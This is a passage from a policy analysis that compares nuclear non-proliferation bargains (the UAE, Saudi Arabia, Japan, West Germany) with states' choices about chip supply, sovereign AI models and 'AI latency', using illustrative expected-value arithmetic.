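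Saudi Arabia has obtained different terms. In 2008 it made a preliminary arrangement with Washington to forgo sensitive nuclear technology, the Arms Control Association reported in 2009, but it never made this binding. Its July 2026 agreement with the Trump administration leaves it a path to enriching uranium up to 20 percent and does not require the Additional Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The association opposes the deal and notes that Saudi officials have threatened to match any Iranian nuclear weapon. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published by AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, explains that enrichment would have to wait for a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. In early December AGSI expected the deal to take effect within the month.

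Saudi Arabia and the UAE could both import fuel, and both have Iran as a neighbour across the Gulf. Saudi Arabia's insistence on enrichment suggests that it values the option itself, whether as a hedge, for status or as a basis for industry. The UAE protected itself against a neighbour getting a better deal by having the United States confirm in 2009 that its terms would be no less favourable than those given to any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. The Saudi agreement could therefore reopen the Emirati one, and The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, raised the possibility that countries with 123 agreements have the right to renegotiate them.

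### Chips as the supplier's lever

Washington's main source of leverage in AI is its control over advanced chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. American law lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decide which exports need a licence, and the bureau has changed its policy on the UAE several times.

| Date | What Washington did | Effect on the UAE |
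|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for selling China the most advanced chips and the machines that make them | None directly |
| November 2023 | Extended the chip requirement to dozens more countries, and to firms with Chinese headquarters wherever they operate | Emirati buyers needed a licence |
| January 2025 | Issued the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing plan that capped most countries' purchases | A cap, had the rule taken effect |
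| May 2025 | Abandoned that plan, and enforced licences only for listed countries and firms with headquarters in China and certain other states | Buyers still needed a licence, and large approvals followed |
| July 2026 | Moved the UAE onto a list of close export-control partners | Government agencies, two Emirati companies and eight American ones could buy without a licence |
| November 2026 | Added restrictions on firms that get round chip controls through data centres abroad | Probably closer checks on who uses Emirati data centres |

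Wise (2026), a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, notes that the department confirmed in May that its 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms still applies now that the diffusion rule has ended. In January, though, the bureau eased its review of licences for some chips bound for China.

The regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, but the bureau does not enforce it for most of the world, as it acknowledges in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Britain and South Korea can buy these chips without a licence because of this enforcement policy, which the bureau could change much faster than Congress could pass a law.

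The United States also organises its partners through Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Members commit to protecting sensitive technology and relying less on suppliers that might coerce them, by which Washington chiefly means China. The UAE joined in January 2026, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), and in November it was one of nine American partners that pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology. Nuclear suppliers formed a similar club in the 1970s and attach conditions to enrichment and reprocessing technology. Pax Silica aims to shape where members buy and whom they supply, but not to stop any of them from training a model.

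### G42's change of suppliers

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. It used to work closely with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2023 G42 reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department to reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties, according to Bloomberg's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024).

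Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft said both companies had committed to security standards and compliance with American trade law in a binding agreement, drawn up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, explained the American interest by pointing to G42's work with Huawei and saying, "We have an interest in changing that picture" (Silicon UK, *White House Says Microsoft's G42 AI Deal 'Positive' As It Ousted Huawei*). By the end of the year, Washington had cleared advanced chips for export to the UAE under the deal, although a House committee had found that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research (Axios, *Scoop: Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*, 2024).

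Washington threatened a penalty, said how to avoid it, and rewarded compliance, as it had done with Seoul over reactor credits. G42 could comply because the demand was specific. It had to remove a list of Huawei machines, and nobody had to decide how capable an AI model was.

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Its centrepiece is a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, expected to cost more than $30 billion. The campus will house Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return, the UAE agreed to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States, a commitment it reaffirmed this July, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Later in 2025 Washington approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42 and the same number for Humain,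 a Saudi state-backed company.

The July 2026 rule went further, and took effect ten days after the Commerce Department lifted its ban on Anthropic's newest models. The bureau justified the rule by citing the UAE's help in the American war against Iran, its military ties and its investments in the United States. The security relationship therefore directly affected AI. American protection had reduced allies' need for a bomb, but the UAE's defence ties improved its supply of the hardware for a frontier model, which raises *s*, the chance of success.

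### The clause about becoming American

The licence-free status of G42 and its cloud company, Core42, expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

No one seems to know what the clause requires. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export lawyers had never seen anything like it. It might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake, or putting the most sensitive business under a separate American board. The article suggests that Washington may want a way out if chips leak to China, leverage in wider economic talks, or a stake in the company, as it has taken in Intel. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's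 *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to keep its status without restructuring.

American ownership would damage part of G42's business, which is selling governments in the Middle East and Africa computing that they can use under their own legal control. American law enforcement can obtain data from American companies with a warrant, wherever the data is stored, so customers who wanted to be out of reach of American law would have to buy from another company.

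In November 2026 Washington approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centres there, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). The other 100,000 or so, for Qatar's state AI company, are nearly three times what Washington approved for G42 in 2025. The July rule contains no equivalent of the 2009 promise to the UAE that no neighbour would get better terms.

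### What the UAE gave up in AI

The published rule specifies who may receive chips and does not forbid training a frontier model, though separate rules against dangerous end uses and end users still apply. Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry, have licence-free access with no expiry date, so a ministry could in principle buy the chips for a training run itself. This access does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. G42's 2023 understanding was secret and may have included a limit on training, but Emirati institutions kept releasing models after it.

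The UAE's best-known models are the Falcon series from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. In September 2023 the institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open-weight models in the world. It had 180 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Its successors were much smaller. The largest Falcon 3 model, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1 model, released in 2025, had 34 billion.

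Competition is a more likely explanation than restraint for the institute's retreat from the largest models, even though the retreat followed the deal with Washington. American and Chinese companies were spending far more on their largest models, and the institute could still do well with small, efficient ones. The UAE's more recent access to chips would allow a larger attempt. G42's 35,000 chips are more than three times the number South Korea intends to buy for its frontier program, though G42's are an older generation.

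Emirati developers have not given up Chinese software either. K2 Think, a reasoning model that a university in Abu Dhabi released with G42 in September 2025, is adapted from an open-weight Alibaba model. South Korea's science ministry eliminated Naver for using one Alibaba component, but American officials seem to have cared more about Chinese hardware and about chips reaching China than about Chinese software.

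In its 2009 nuclear trade, the UAE renounced a capability but stayed free to choose its suppliers, and it soon chose a South Korean one. In the AI trade, its flagship company gave up a set of suppliers and kept the right to build models. The nuclear trade is therefore a poor precedent for persuading a state to forgo a frontier model, because Washington never asked the UAE to forgo one.

### What civilian value does to the decision

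AI's value to the civilian economy does not make restraint hopeless, because a state may be able to buy AI services without having its own program. Under the 2009 agreement, the UAE gave up enrichment but could still get nuclear electricity, which was worth a great deal to it. In the rule, *V* should therefore include only what a state gains from having its own program and could not buy. Whatever it can buy belongs in *L*, the loss if the supplier cuts it off.

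Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is worth 100 to a country, with 90 coming from using good models and 10 from owning one. A national program has a 0.3 chance of success, and its cost and penalties total 8, so the state builds if the program's expected value exceeds 8. Setting *V* to the full 100 gives 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the state would build however reliable its supplier is, but this wrongly includes value the state could get by buying access. With a fully reliable supplier, the program is worth only 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the state buys. If the chance of losing access is 0.2, the program is worth 0.3 × (0.2 × 90 + 10) = 8.4, and the state builds.

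Civilian value therefore makes reliable supply more important, but a state can still choose restraint if its supply is secure. *L* was modest for reactor fuel because the UAE could turn to another seller. It is large and growing for frontier models, which have few sellers.

The division into 90 and 10 is the weak point of this argument. If a few companies can eventually charge almost whatever they like for their models, most of the value will go to their owners, and *V* will be much larger. The UAE has partly insured itself against this by buying shares. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. If those companies capture most of the gains from AI, the UAE will receive a share without training its own models. But its stakes give it no control. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing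 discloses no Gulf investor with 5 percent or more, and every foreign user lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June, whether or not their government had invested in the company.

### Whether a supplier can control the inputs

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the analyst Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison altogether. They make the same general-purpose-technology objection as Klyman and Piliero, and add that the most important use of nuclear technology has always been the bomb. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn think nothing in AI does.

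The usual reply is that chips come close. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML makes, and Nvidia dominates their design. Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers have already brought large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, that Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They argue that export controls give the leading country some time but cannot stop the technology from spreading.

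G42's decision to drop Huawei supports the reply, because a company chaired by the national security adviser changed suppliers to get American chips. Smuggling could hardly have replaced those chips, since a one-gigawatt cluster needs hundreds of thousands of them, which are hard to buy in secret or hide. Nuclear controls have leaked as well. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

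But the UAE agreed only to a modest demand. A government might drop one equipment supplier to get chips and still refuse to give up training its own models. Chip supply also provides leverage only while the alternatives are worse, and that leverage shrinks as Huawei's chips improve.

Horowitz and Kahn add that if open-weight models a little behind the leaders are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips. They rightly count this against any attempt to stop AI from spreading. But it favors restraint on national frontier programs, because a government also has less reason to train its own model if frontier models are only slightly more useful than open-weight ones.

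### Is there a line between fuel and enrichment in AI?

The obvious candidate for a similar promise in AI is for a state to run models but not train them. Most of the civilian benefit comes from running models, and the greatest risk of a new dangerous capability comes from training them.

Such a promise would be hard to verify. A country that has renounced enrichment should not have a building full of centrifuges, but the same data centre chips can both train models and run them. Training a large model needs many chips with very fast connections between them. Inspectors might look for such clusters, but companies that run large models want similar ones. Developers also now train models partly by running them on a problem many times and having them learn from the results, so training and running increasingly look alike. Adapting an open-weight model falls somewhere between the two.

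Negotiators could instead limit the amount of computing in a single training run. Any limit would be arbitrary, and they would have to lower it as algorithms improved. Enrichment is also a matter of degree, which is why the 2009 agreement banned it entirely in the UAE instead of setting a maximum percentage. The UAE had no enrichment industry to lose then, but an outright ban on training would hurt its existing AI industry by ruling out Falcon and a great deal of ordinary research.

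Even a clear line would leave the buyer dependent on the supplier. A power reactor typically runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and its owner can store the next load. Chips also keep working if the supplier stops selling them, though they fall behind within a few years. But access to a model over the network can end in an afternoon, as it did in June, and the Abu Dhabi campus would not prevent that.

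The campus faces other threats. In March 2026, attacks in the Iran war damaged Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of its zones there. In November, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad.

A local copy of a frontier model's parameters would be the closest equivalent to a store of reactor fuel, and might stay useful for a year or two after supply was cut off. The July rule did not require any American developer to share a copy, but a supplier that wanted a state to give up training its own models would probably have to offer one.

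## Japan: keeping the ability to build without building

With American consent, Japan has spent half a century developing the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess used reactor fuel, both of which the United Arab Emirates promised in 2009 never to do. Japan owns enough separated plutonium for a large arsenal. It also belongs to the NPT, accepts inspections of all its nuclear material, and has refused to possess nuclear weapons since Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced that policy in 1967. Like South Korea, it relies on American protection.

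In 2002 Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, defined nuclear hedging as a strategy of keeping, or seeming to keep, a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons with the country's own technology within several weeks to a few years. Latency is the technical ability alone. The Netherlands has latency because it hosts a large enrichment plant, but few people think its government is hedging. People have argued since the 1960s about whether Japan's government is.

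### Plutonium without a bomb

Japan imports almost all its fuel. In the 1950s its planners hoped to end this dependence with fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. That required reprocessing, and Japan built a pilot plant at Tokai with help from Saint-Gobain, the French company behind South Korea's reprocessing deal. Jimmy Carter tried to stop Tokai from opening in 1977, the year after Park Chung-hee gave up that deal. The Japanese government refused to back down, and after months of talks Washington let the plant start on limited terms. In 1988 a new agreement gave Japan long-term American consent to reprocess.

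The breeder program failed. The prototype reactor, Monju, ran for only about 250 days in two decades before the government decided to scrap it in 2016. The full-scale reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, under construction since 1993, has missed more than two dozen completion dates. But Britain and France reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract, and at the end of 2024 Japan had about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, between 8 and 9 tonnes of it on Japanese soil. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the domestic stock alone is enough for about a thousand. Most of the plutonium is reactor-grade, which makes a reliable weapon harder, but not impossible, to design.

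Japanese officials have looked at building nuclear weapons several times, according to documents and accounts that came out decades later. A 1969 Foreign Ministry paper recommended going without them for the time being while keeping the economic and technical potential to make them. At about the same time, academics working for the cabinet's research office concluded that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs, but that doing so would alarm its neighbours and isolate it. Yasuhiro Nakasone, who ran the Defense Agency in 1970, later recalled an estimate that developing nuclear weapons would take five years and 200 billion yen, and that the main obstacle was the lack of a test site. In 2006 the newspaper Sankei reported an internal government estimate that a prototype warhead would take three to five years.

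So 36 years of reactor building and tonnes of plutonium had hardly shortened the estimate. Fissile material is only part of a weapon, and Japan had never developed the rest. This fits Sagan's complaint that people exaggerate how quickly technically advanced states could build a bomb.

The plutonium doesn't prove that Japan plans to hedge either, because there are local and bureaucratic reasons to keep the Rokkasho reprocessing plant going. The host prefecture agreed to store used fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it, and has an agreement that the fuel would be removed if the project ended. Power companies would then have to find somewhere else to put thousands of tonnes of it.

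### What latency has bought Japan

Japanese leaders have sometimes made use of their ability to build nuclear weapons, usually by mentioning it. In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, Sato told the American ambassador that it was only common sense for Japan to have nuclear weapons if others did. The next month Lyndon Johnson assured him that the United States would defend Japan. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976, after negotiating inspection terms comparable to Western Europe's. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister and later prime minister, argued that nuclear power stations gave Japan a tacit deterrent because the country could make a warhead fairly quickly.

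Research on whether latency deters attackers is divided. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach used a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants and found in 2015 that states with such plants were less likely to become targets in military disputes. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark later found little sign that latency reliably deters. States with latency also tend to be rich and well protected, so the effect of latency itself is hard to isolate.

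The evidence that latency gives a state influence over its protector is somewhat better. Tristan Volpe, who has studied how states bargain with nuclear technology, argues that latency gives the most leverage at a middle stage, when a state is far enough along for its threat to build to be believable but not so far that nobody trusts its promise to stop. Japan has been near that stage for decades. In the rule's terms, latency lowers *L*, the loss if protection fails, because Japan could eventually arm itself. If latency also makes Washington more attentive, it lowers *p* as well.

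### Noetra

Japan's AI effort also has a civilian purpose. Since 2024 the economy ministry has subsidised computing for Japanese developers through its GENIAC scheme, and Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the ministry planned to put about 1 trillion yen, a little over $6 billion, into a domestic foundation model over five years. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, which distributes the ministry's research money, has since selected an initiative called Noetra.

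Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that 44 companies and organisations, including MUFG Bank, have invested in Noetra. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, is working on the research with a national research institute and industrial firms such as Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. They plan a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, almost three times as many as South Korea wants for its frontier program. At the price Seoul expects to pay, the cluster would cost about $8 billion, more than all the reported public money, which helps explain why there are so many investors.

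Noetra's stated aim is to develop Japanese models for robots and other machines in factories, transport, hospitals and power grids. Japanese manufacturers have operating data that American AI companies lack. Because several participants compete with one another, it matters that they could train shared models without any raw data leaving the plant that produced it.

That aim does not include competing with the best general-purpose models, so Noetra belongs on the third rung of the ladder. It would still give Japan a training cluster and engineers who know how to train large models. Reactors gave Japan a similar ability in nuclear technology, and in both cases the ability came from an industry the country wanted for other reasons.

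The cluster will age much faster than the plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, while a chip that is the best available in 2026 will be ordinary by the end of the decade. Japan would then need to buy new chips from an American company, under American rules. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips jointly with other middle powers and supporting Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker, but does not expect these measures to close the gap in computing.

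### "AI latency" for Europe

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (2026), Guy Ward-Jackson of the Tony Blair Institute and Keegan McBride of the University of Oxford use Japan's nuclear position to advise European governments. They reject building a fully European set of AI technology, citing an estimate that it would take $300 billion and ten years. They also reject simply adopting foreign AI as fast as possible, because Europe would have nothing to fall back on in a crisis. They instead recommend "AI latency", the capacity to build a good enough model quickly if access to the best ones suddenly ends.

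They do not expect all of Europe to agree, so they want a coalition of willing states, each with a strong open-source institution at home. France could use the AI company Mistral, and Britain a larger version of AISI. The strategy has five elements.

1. A flagship program adapts and distills leading open-weight models. A permanent laboratory would keep the expertise. Singapore's SEA-LION program, which adapts American and Chinese open-weight models, is the example to follow.
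2. The coalition invests in high-quality datasets and shared computing on its own soil, enough for serious training runs.
3. It develops people with experience of every stage, from preparing data to testing and deployment, and gets them working together.
4. Governments buy some open-source AI and practise switching between suppliers, so that replacing a model in a ministry becomes routine.
5. Members agree in advance on what would activate the emergency effort.

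The paper compares the last element to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. Its possible triggers include sudden export restrictions, diverging regulation, and loss of access that affects critical sectors. Without an agreed threshold, according to the paper, governments would be paralysed when speed matters most.

Their essay appeared on 11 May 2026, a month before the American cut-off, which would have been an awkward first case for the plan. The ban was a sudden export restriction, but it is hard to name a critical sector that lost anything it depended on. A coalition that activated its plan on the first day would have been eighteen days into an emergency build when the ban ended, while one that waited for proof of lasting harm would correctly have done nothing.

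A trigger sensitive enough to save time will sometimes produce false alarms, and each one would pull engineers and chips away from their normal work. Governments could reduce this disruption by activating in stages, switching ministries to a spare model first and starting a large training run only after a ban had lasted some months, though the model from that run would then arrive later.

### A late bomb and a late model

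A two-year delay puts an AI model two years further behind its competitors, but it does not make a warhead less destructive. Suppose Japan had decided in 2006 to build a warhead and finished in 2011, two years later than it hoped. It would have been exposed for those two years, but the nuclear powers' better weapons would not have made its warhead harmless. Japan would also have needed a way to deliver the warhead and protect it from attack.

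The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

At 14 points a year, a four-month lag is about 5 points (14 × 4/12), so a state that starts from the best open-weight model starts that far behind. If it launches a twelve-month emergency build and matches the frontier as it stood on the first day, it finishes 14 points behind. That is close to the gap between the best score in June 2025, held by OpenAI's o3-pro, and the best in June 2026, held by Claude Fable 5.

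The gap may be more than five points, since Epoch AI measured an average of 8 over the same months, partly because the frontier was then rising faster than its trend. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July, was about five points behind, scoring 157.3 when Fable 5 held the record at 162.5. A closed model had first passed Kimi K3's score a little over four months earlier. Epoch AI had previously put the gap at three months and 7 points, so it is not shrinking on this index.

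The table takes both figures and shows where a state would stand a year after losing access.

| What the state does after the cut-off | Points behind after a year, if open-weight models start 5 behind | If they start 8 behind |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads each new open-weight model as it appears | 5 | 8 |
| Keeps today's open-weight model because developers stop publishing | 19 | 22 |
| Spends the year matching the frontier of the first day | 14 | 14 |

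As long as others keep publishing good models that the state can download for free, the emergency build is a waste of effort unless it takes less time than the open-weight lag, which is about four months by the first estimate and seven by the second. If publication stops, the build gains the state 5 to 8 points over a copy it already has, assuming it can match, within a year, the American frontier as it stood when the build began. South Korea's best competitors needed more than a year to get close to it.

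Latency therefore helps with AI mainly by shortening the build. Each month saved narrows the gap with the frontier by a little over one point. A standing laboratory with its data prepared and its cluster running might finish in six months and arrive 7 points behind. In the nuclear case, a faster build reduces the time a country spends exposed but doesn't change the weapon it ends up with.

Open-weight publication is also less dependable than it looks. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and they learn much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American laboratories and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow them closely. If Washington withheld the best American models from foreigners for a long time, Chinese developers would have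 less to learn from, and open-weight models would fall further behind the frontier just when other states needed them. A lag of thirteen and a half months comes to about 16 points, roughly the gap the emergency build would leave.

The first element of AI latency has a similar weakness. A laboratory that improves its models by distilling the best American ones would lose access to them in a cut-off, so its output over the previous year would overstate what it could do alone. A coalition can check this by having its engineers train one model each year without help from closed foreign models.

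### "Good enough" and thin margins

All this matters less if a state can do what it needs with a model some way behind the best. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that models "simply near the front of the pack" are enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, from manufacturing to healthcare and shipping, if organisations build them properly into their work. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters loses nothing when a better one comes out, because the old model still works, as an old bomb does.

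Leicht thinks this underestimates how narrow the margins of competition will become. He expects firms with weaker AI to lose business to rivals with stronger AI. High-frequency traders already spend heavily to save microseconds for a similar reason. He also argues that a government with weaker AI may be overwhelmed by the regulatory filings, lawsuits and synthetic media that other people's AI produces, and that a country whose attackers have better models than its defenders takes an unacceptable security risk.

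His trading example is a special case, because in that market the fastest firm takes nearly all the profit. A small disadvantage matters less in most markets, and a haulage company can survive for years with a slightly worse scheduling system. His point about security is harder to answer, because open-weight models seem to lag more in hacking than they do overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking lag at six to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI found a lag of four to seven months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that the overall gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

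How much that lag hurts a defender depends on which models the attackers have. A criminal gang shut out by the same American ban would also be using open-weight models, so a Japanese bank relying on a spare model would be about even with it. The bank would be at a disadvantage against attackers with stolen or jailbroken models, which Leicht expects some to have, and against a state like China, which has its own laboratories.

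RUSI and Leicht therefore disagree mostly about how much of a country's loss would come from tasks with a fixed standard and how much from contests against a better-equipped opponent. This matters because a spare model recovers less of the loss from contests. Under the rule, the stronger state in the June example built because its program was worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9 against a cost of 8. If a spare model recovers 40 of the 100 the state would lose, the program is worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 60 = 5.4, and the state relies on its supplier. If nearly all the loss comes from contests and the spare model recovers only 10, the program is worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 90 = 8.1, and the state still builds.

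These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of the spare model, but they show how AI latency could encourage restraint by removing part of the reason for a frontier program, as the ability to make a bomb may have removed part of Japan's reason to build one. This works only while latency can recover a large share of the total loss.

Leicht himself wants European allies to keep a developer like Mistral as a joint fallback in case of a cut-off. But he warns that a national champion fails slowly, and that ministers who have put a few hundred million into it will keep waiting for it to catch up while pushing hospitals and firms to use its inferior product. Ward-Jackson and McBride's requirement that governments buy some open-source AI could have the same result. Their insistence that governments practise switching suppliers is a partial safeguard, because an office that can move to the spare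 model in a week can also move back.

### Four possible futures

A government that has to decide now cannot know how large the gap will be in five years. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment describe four possible worlds, which differ in the speed of frontier progress and the size of that gap (the frontier premium). They call them Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World. Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large gap. The table places the other three where their names seem to fit best.

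| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What latency is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | slow | small | Little. Free models are close to the best, and changing supplier is easy. |
| Transform or Die | fast | small | Some. A state needs to install each new open-weight model quickly, but has no reason to train its own. |
| Tiered Access | slow | large | Most. Free models are poor substitutes, and an emergency build does not fall far behind while it runs. |
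| Chokepoint World | fast | large | Little, except as insurance for basic services. The build is out of date when it finishes. |

Some illustrative rates show how the last two differ. The frontier on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If progress fell back to that pace and free models were 12 points behind, an emergency build that took a year to match the starting frontier would end only 6 points behind. If the frontier rose by 28 points a year, twice today's rate, the same build would end 28 points behind. It would also have to start by closing a large gap with much less computing power than the leaders. Nor could it learn from their outputs, since Winter-Levy and his colleagues expect laboratories in this world to have learned to prevent distillation.

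So the case for AI latency is weakest in the scenario where a cut-off is most likely and would do the most harm. For that scenario, Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend supply-chain leverage, as Chatham House does. Japan is better placed than most countries to use such leverage, because its companies make materials and equipment that chip factories everywhere use. Nuclear latency was different because a Japanese bomb program would have been most valuable in the crisis that justified it, with American protection gone and an armed enemy nearby.

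Today's situation does not clearly match any of the four cases. Progress is fast by historical standards, and a gap of four to seven months is small for office work but uncomfortable for cyber-defence. A government can prepare for several cases at once, because the ability to run and adapt models domestically is useful in all four. Maintaining the capacity to train large models from scratch is useful mostly if progress slows and access stays restricted.

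### Keeping the capacity busy

Ward-Jackson and McBride answer the objection about cost by pointing out that latent AI capacity can be used between crises. Engineers who adapt models in a crisis can adapt them for firms the rest of the time, and the chips can run public services. This is an advantage over a munitions factory kept for wartime, and it may be why Noetra found 44 investors.

Admirers of Japan's fuel cycle have reason to be careful. Its supporters also promised that it would pay for itself in peacetime by supplying electricity, but Monju produced almost none, only a handful of Japanese reactors burn plutonium fuel, and the authorities now expect Rokkasho to cost more than 14 trillion yen over its lifetime. The government continued the program partly because stopping would have raised awkward questions about what to do with used fuel. A sovereign AI laboratory could become just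 as hard to close once it had a building, a workforce and a minister who had publicly backed it.

Dual use also causes trouble during the emergency. When foreign access ends, every office that used an American model over the network needs domestic chips to run a replacement, while the emergency training run needs the same chips. With Noetra's 27,500 chips, Japan might have to choose between the two uses. A plan for AI latency should set in advance how many chips will keep services running and how many will be used for training. Services will probably have to come first, which lengthens the build, at a little over a point for each added month.

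### Whether AI latency gives leverage

Japan's nuclear latency got Washington's attention because Washington badly wanted Japan not to build a bomb. An American president has much less reason to fear a Japanese language model, and may even welcome one, since Noetra would buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests a threat that might be more effective. Middle powers could jointly threaten to switch to open-weight models if the United States restricted its own models. This would matter to American officials because they want allies to buy American AI rather than Chinese, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The threat is also credible, because a state that has practised switching can do it in weeks. But the June ban is a reason to doubt that the threat would work, since the officials who issued it knew that capable Chinese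 models were free to download.

Washington may also object to the preparations. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, telling governments that they could not combine their Pax Silica commitments with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target was China's new international AI organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a joint European and Japanese laboratory. If the department meant it that way, an ally that tried to build AI latency with others would face some of the pressure that Carter put on Japan over Tokai, and could learn from Japan's success in 1977. Japan held out for months over a plant it had already built, and offered limits on how it would run the plant.

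## Germany: when companies make the decision

The Japanese and South Korean governments each decided to fund domestic models and then looked for companies to build them. Germany came closest to a frontier model of its own without a government program. Aleph Alpha, a startup in Heidelberg, set out to train general models that could compete with American ones. It gave up in 2024 because its chief executive concluded that the models would not be profitable.

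Of the reasons states gave up nuclear weapons, domestic coalitions are the most relevant to this case. Etel Solingen's theory explains how such coalitions led some states to forgo nuclear weapons. West Germany's debate over the NPT in the 1960s is a good example of what companies want when a government is about to give something up.

### Trade, investment and the bomb

Solingen links nuclear policy to how leaders stay in power. Some rely on economic growth through exports, foreign capital and imported technology. They tend to forgo nuclear weapons, because a weapons program is expensive and can also frighten investors, close markets and cut off supplies. Other leaders rely on self-sufficiency, state and military enterprises, and nationalism. They are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, because they have less trade to lose and can present a bomb as proof of the nation's strength.

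Taiwan is one of Solingen's strongest cases. China had tested a bomb in 1964 and threatened to invade, and Taiwan's leaders doubted American protection, yet they gave up their weapons-related work when Washington pressed them. The analyst Joseph Yager had asked why Taiwan's government yielded so readily when others had resisted. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her book *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen answers that the ruling Kuomintang had staked its survival on exports, foreign investment and stability at home. She attributes North Korea's early nuclear work, which Chinese and Soviet protection did not prevent, to its rulers' policy of self-reliance.

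Timing also supports Solingen's argument. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), she pointed out that the threats facing such countries had been roughly constant for thirty years while some of their nuclear policies had changed. Changes in who governed might explain those policy changes, which a constant threat cannot.

In terms of the rule, an outward-looking government faces a large *P*, because its trading partners can impose penalties that hurt its supporters, and it sees little *V* in a bomb. This also helps explain why alliance pressure works better on some states, such as Park Chung-hee's South Korea, than on others.

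Solingen treats this as a tendency. She accepts that Japan had so many reasons to abstain that its decision can't be credited to any single one, and she confines her argument to decisions taken after the NPT opened for signature in 1968. She also says the tendency could be undermined if outward-looking leaders overplay nationalism, lose power to inward-looking rivals, or are hurt by a global slump.

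### West Germany's quarrel with the NPT

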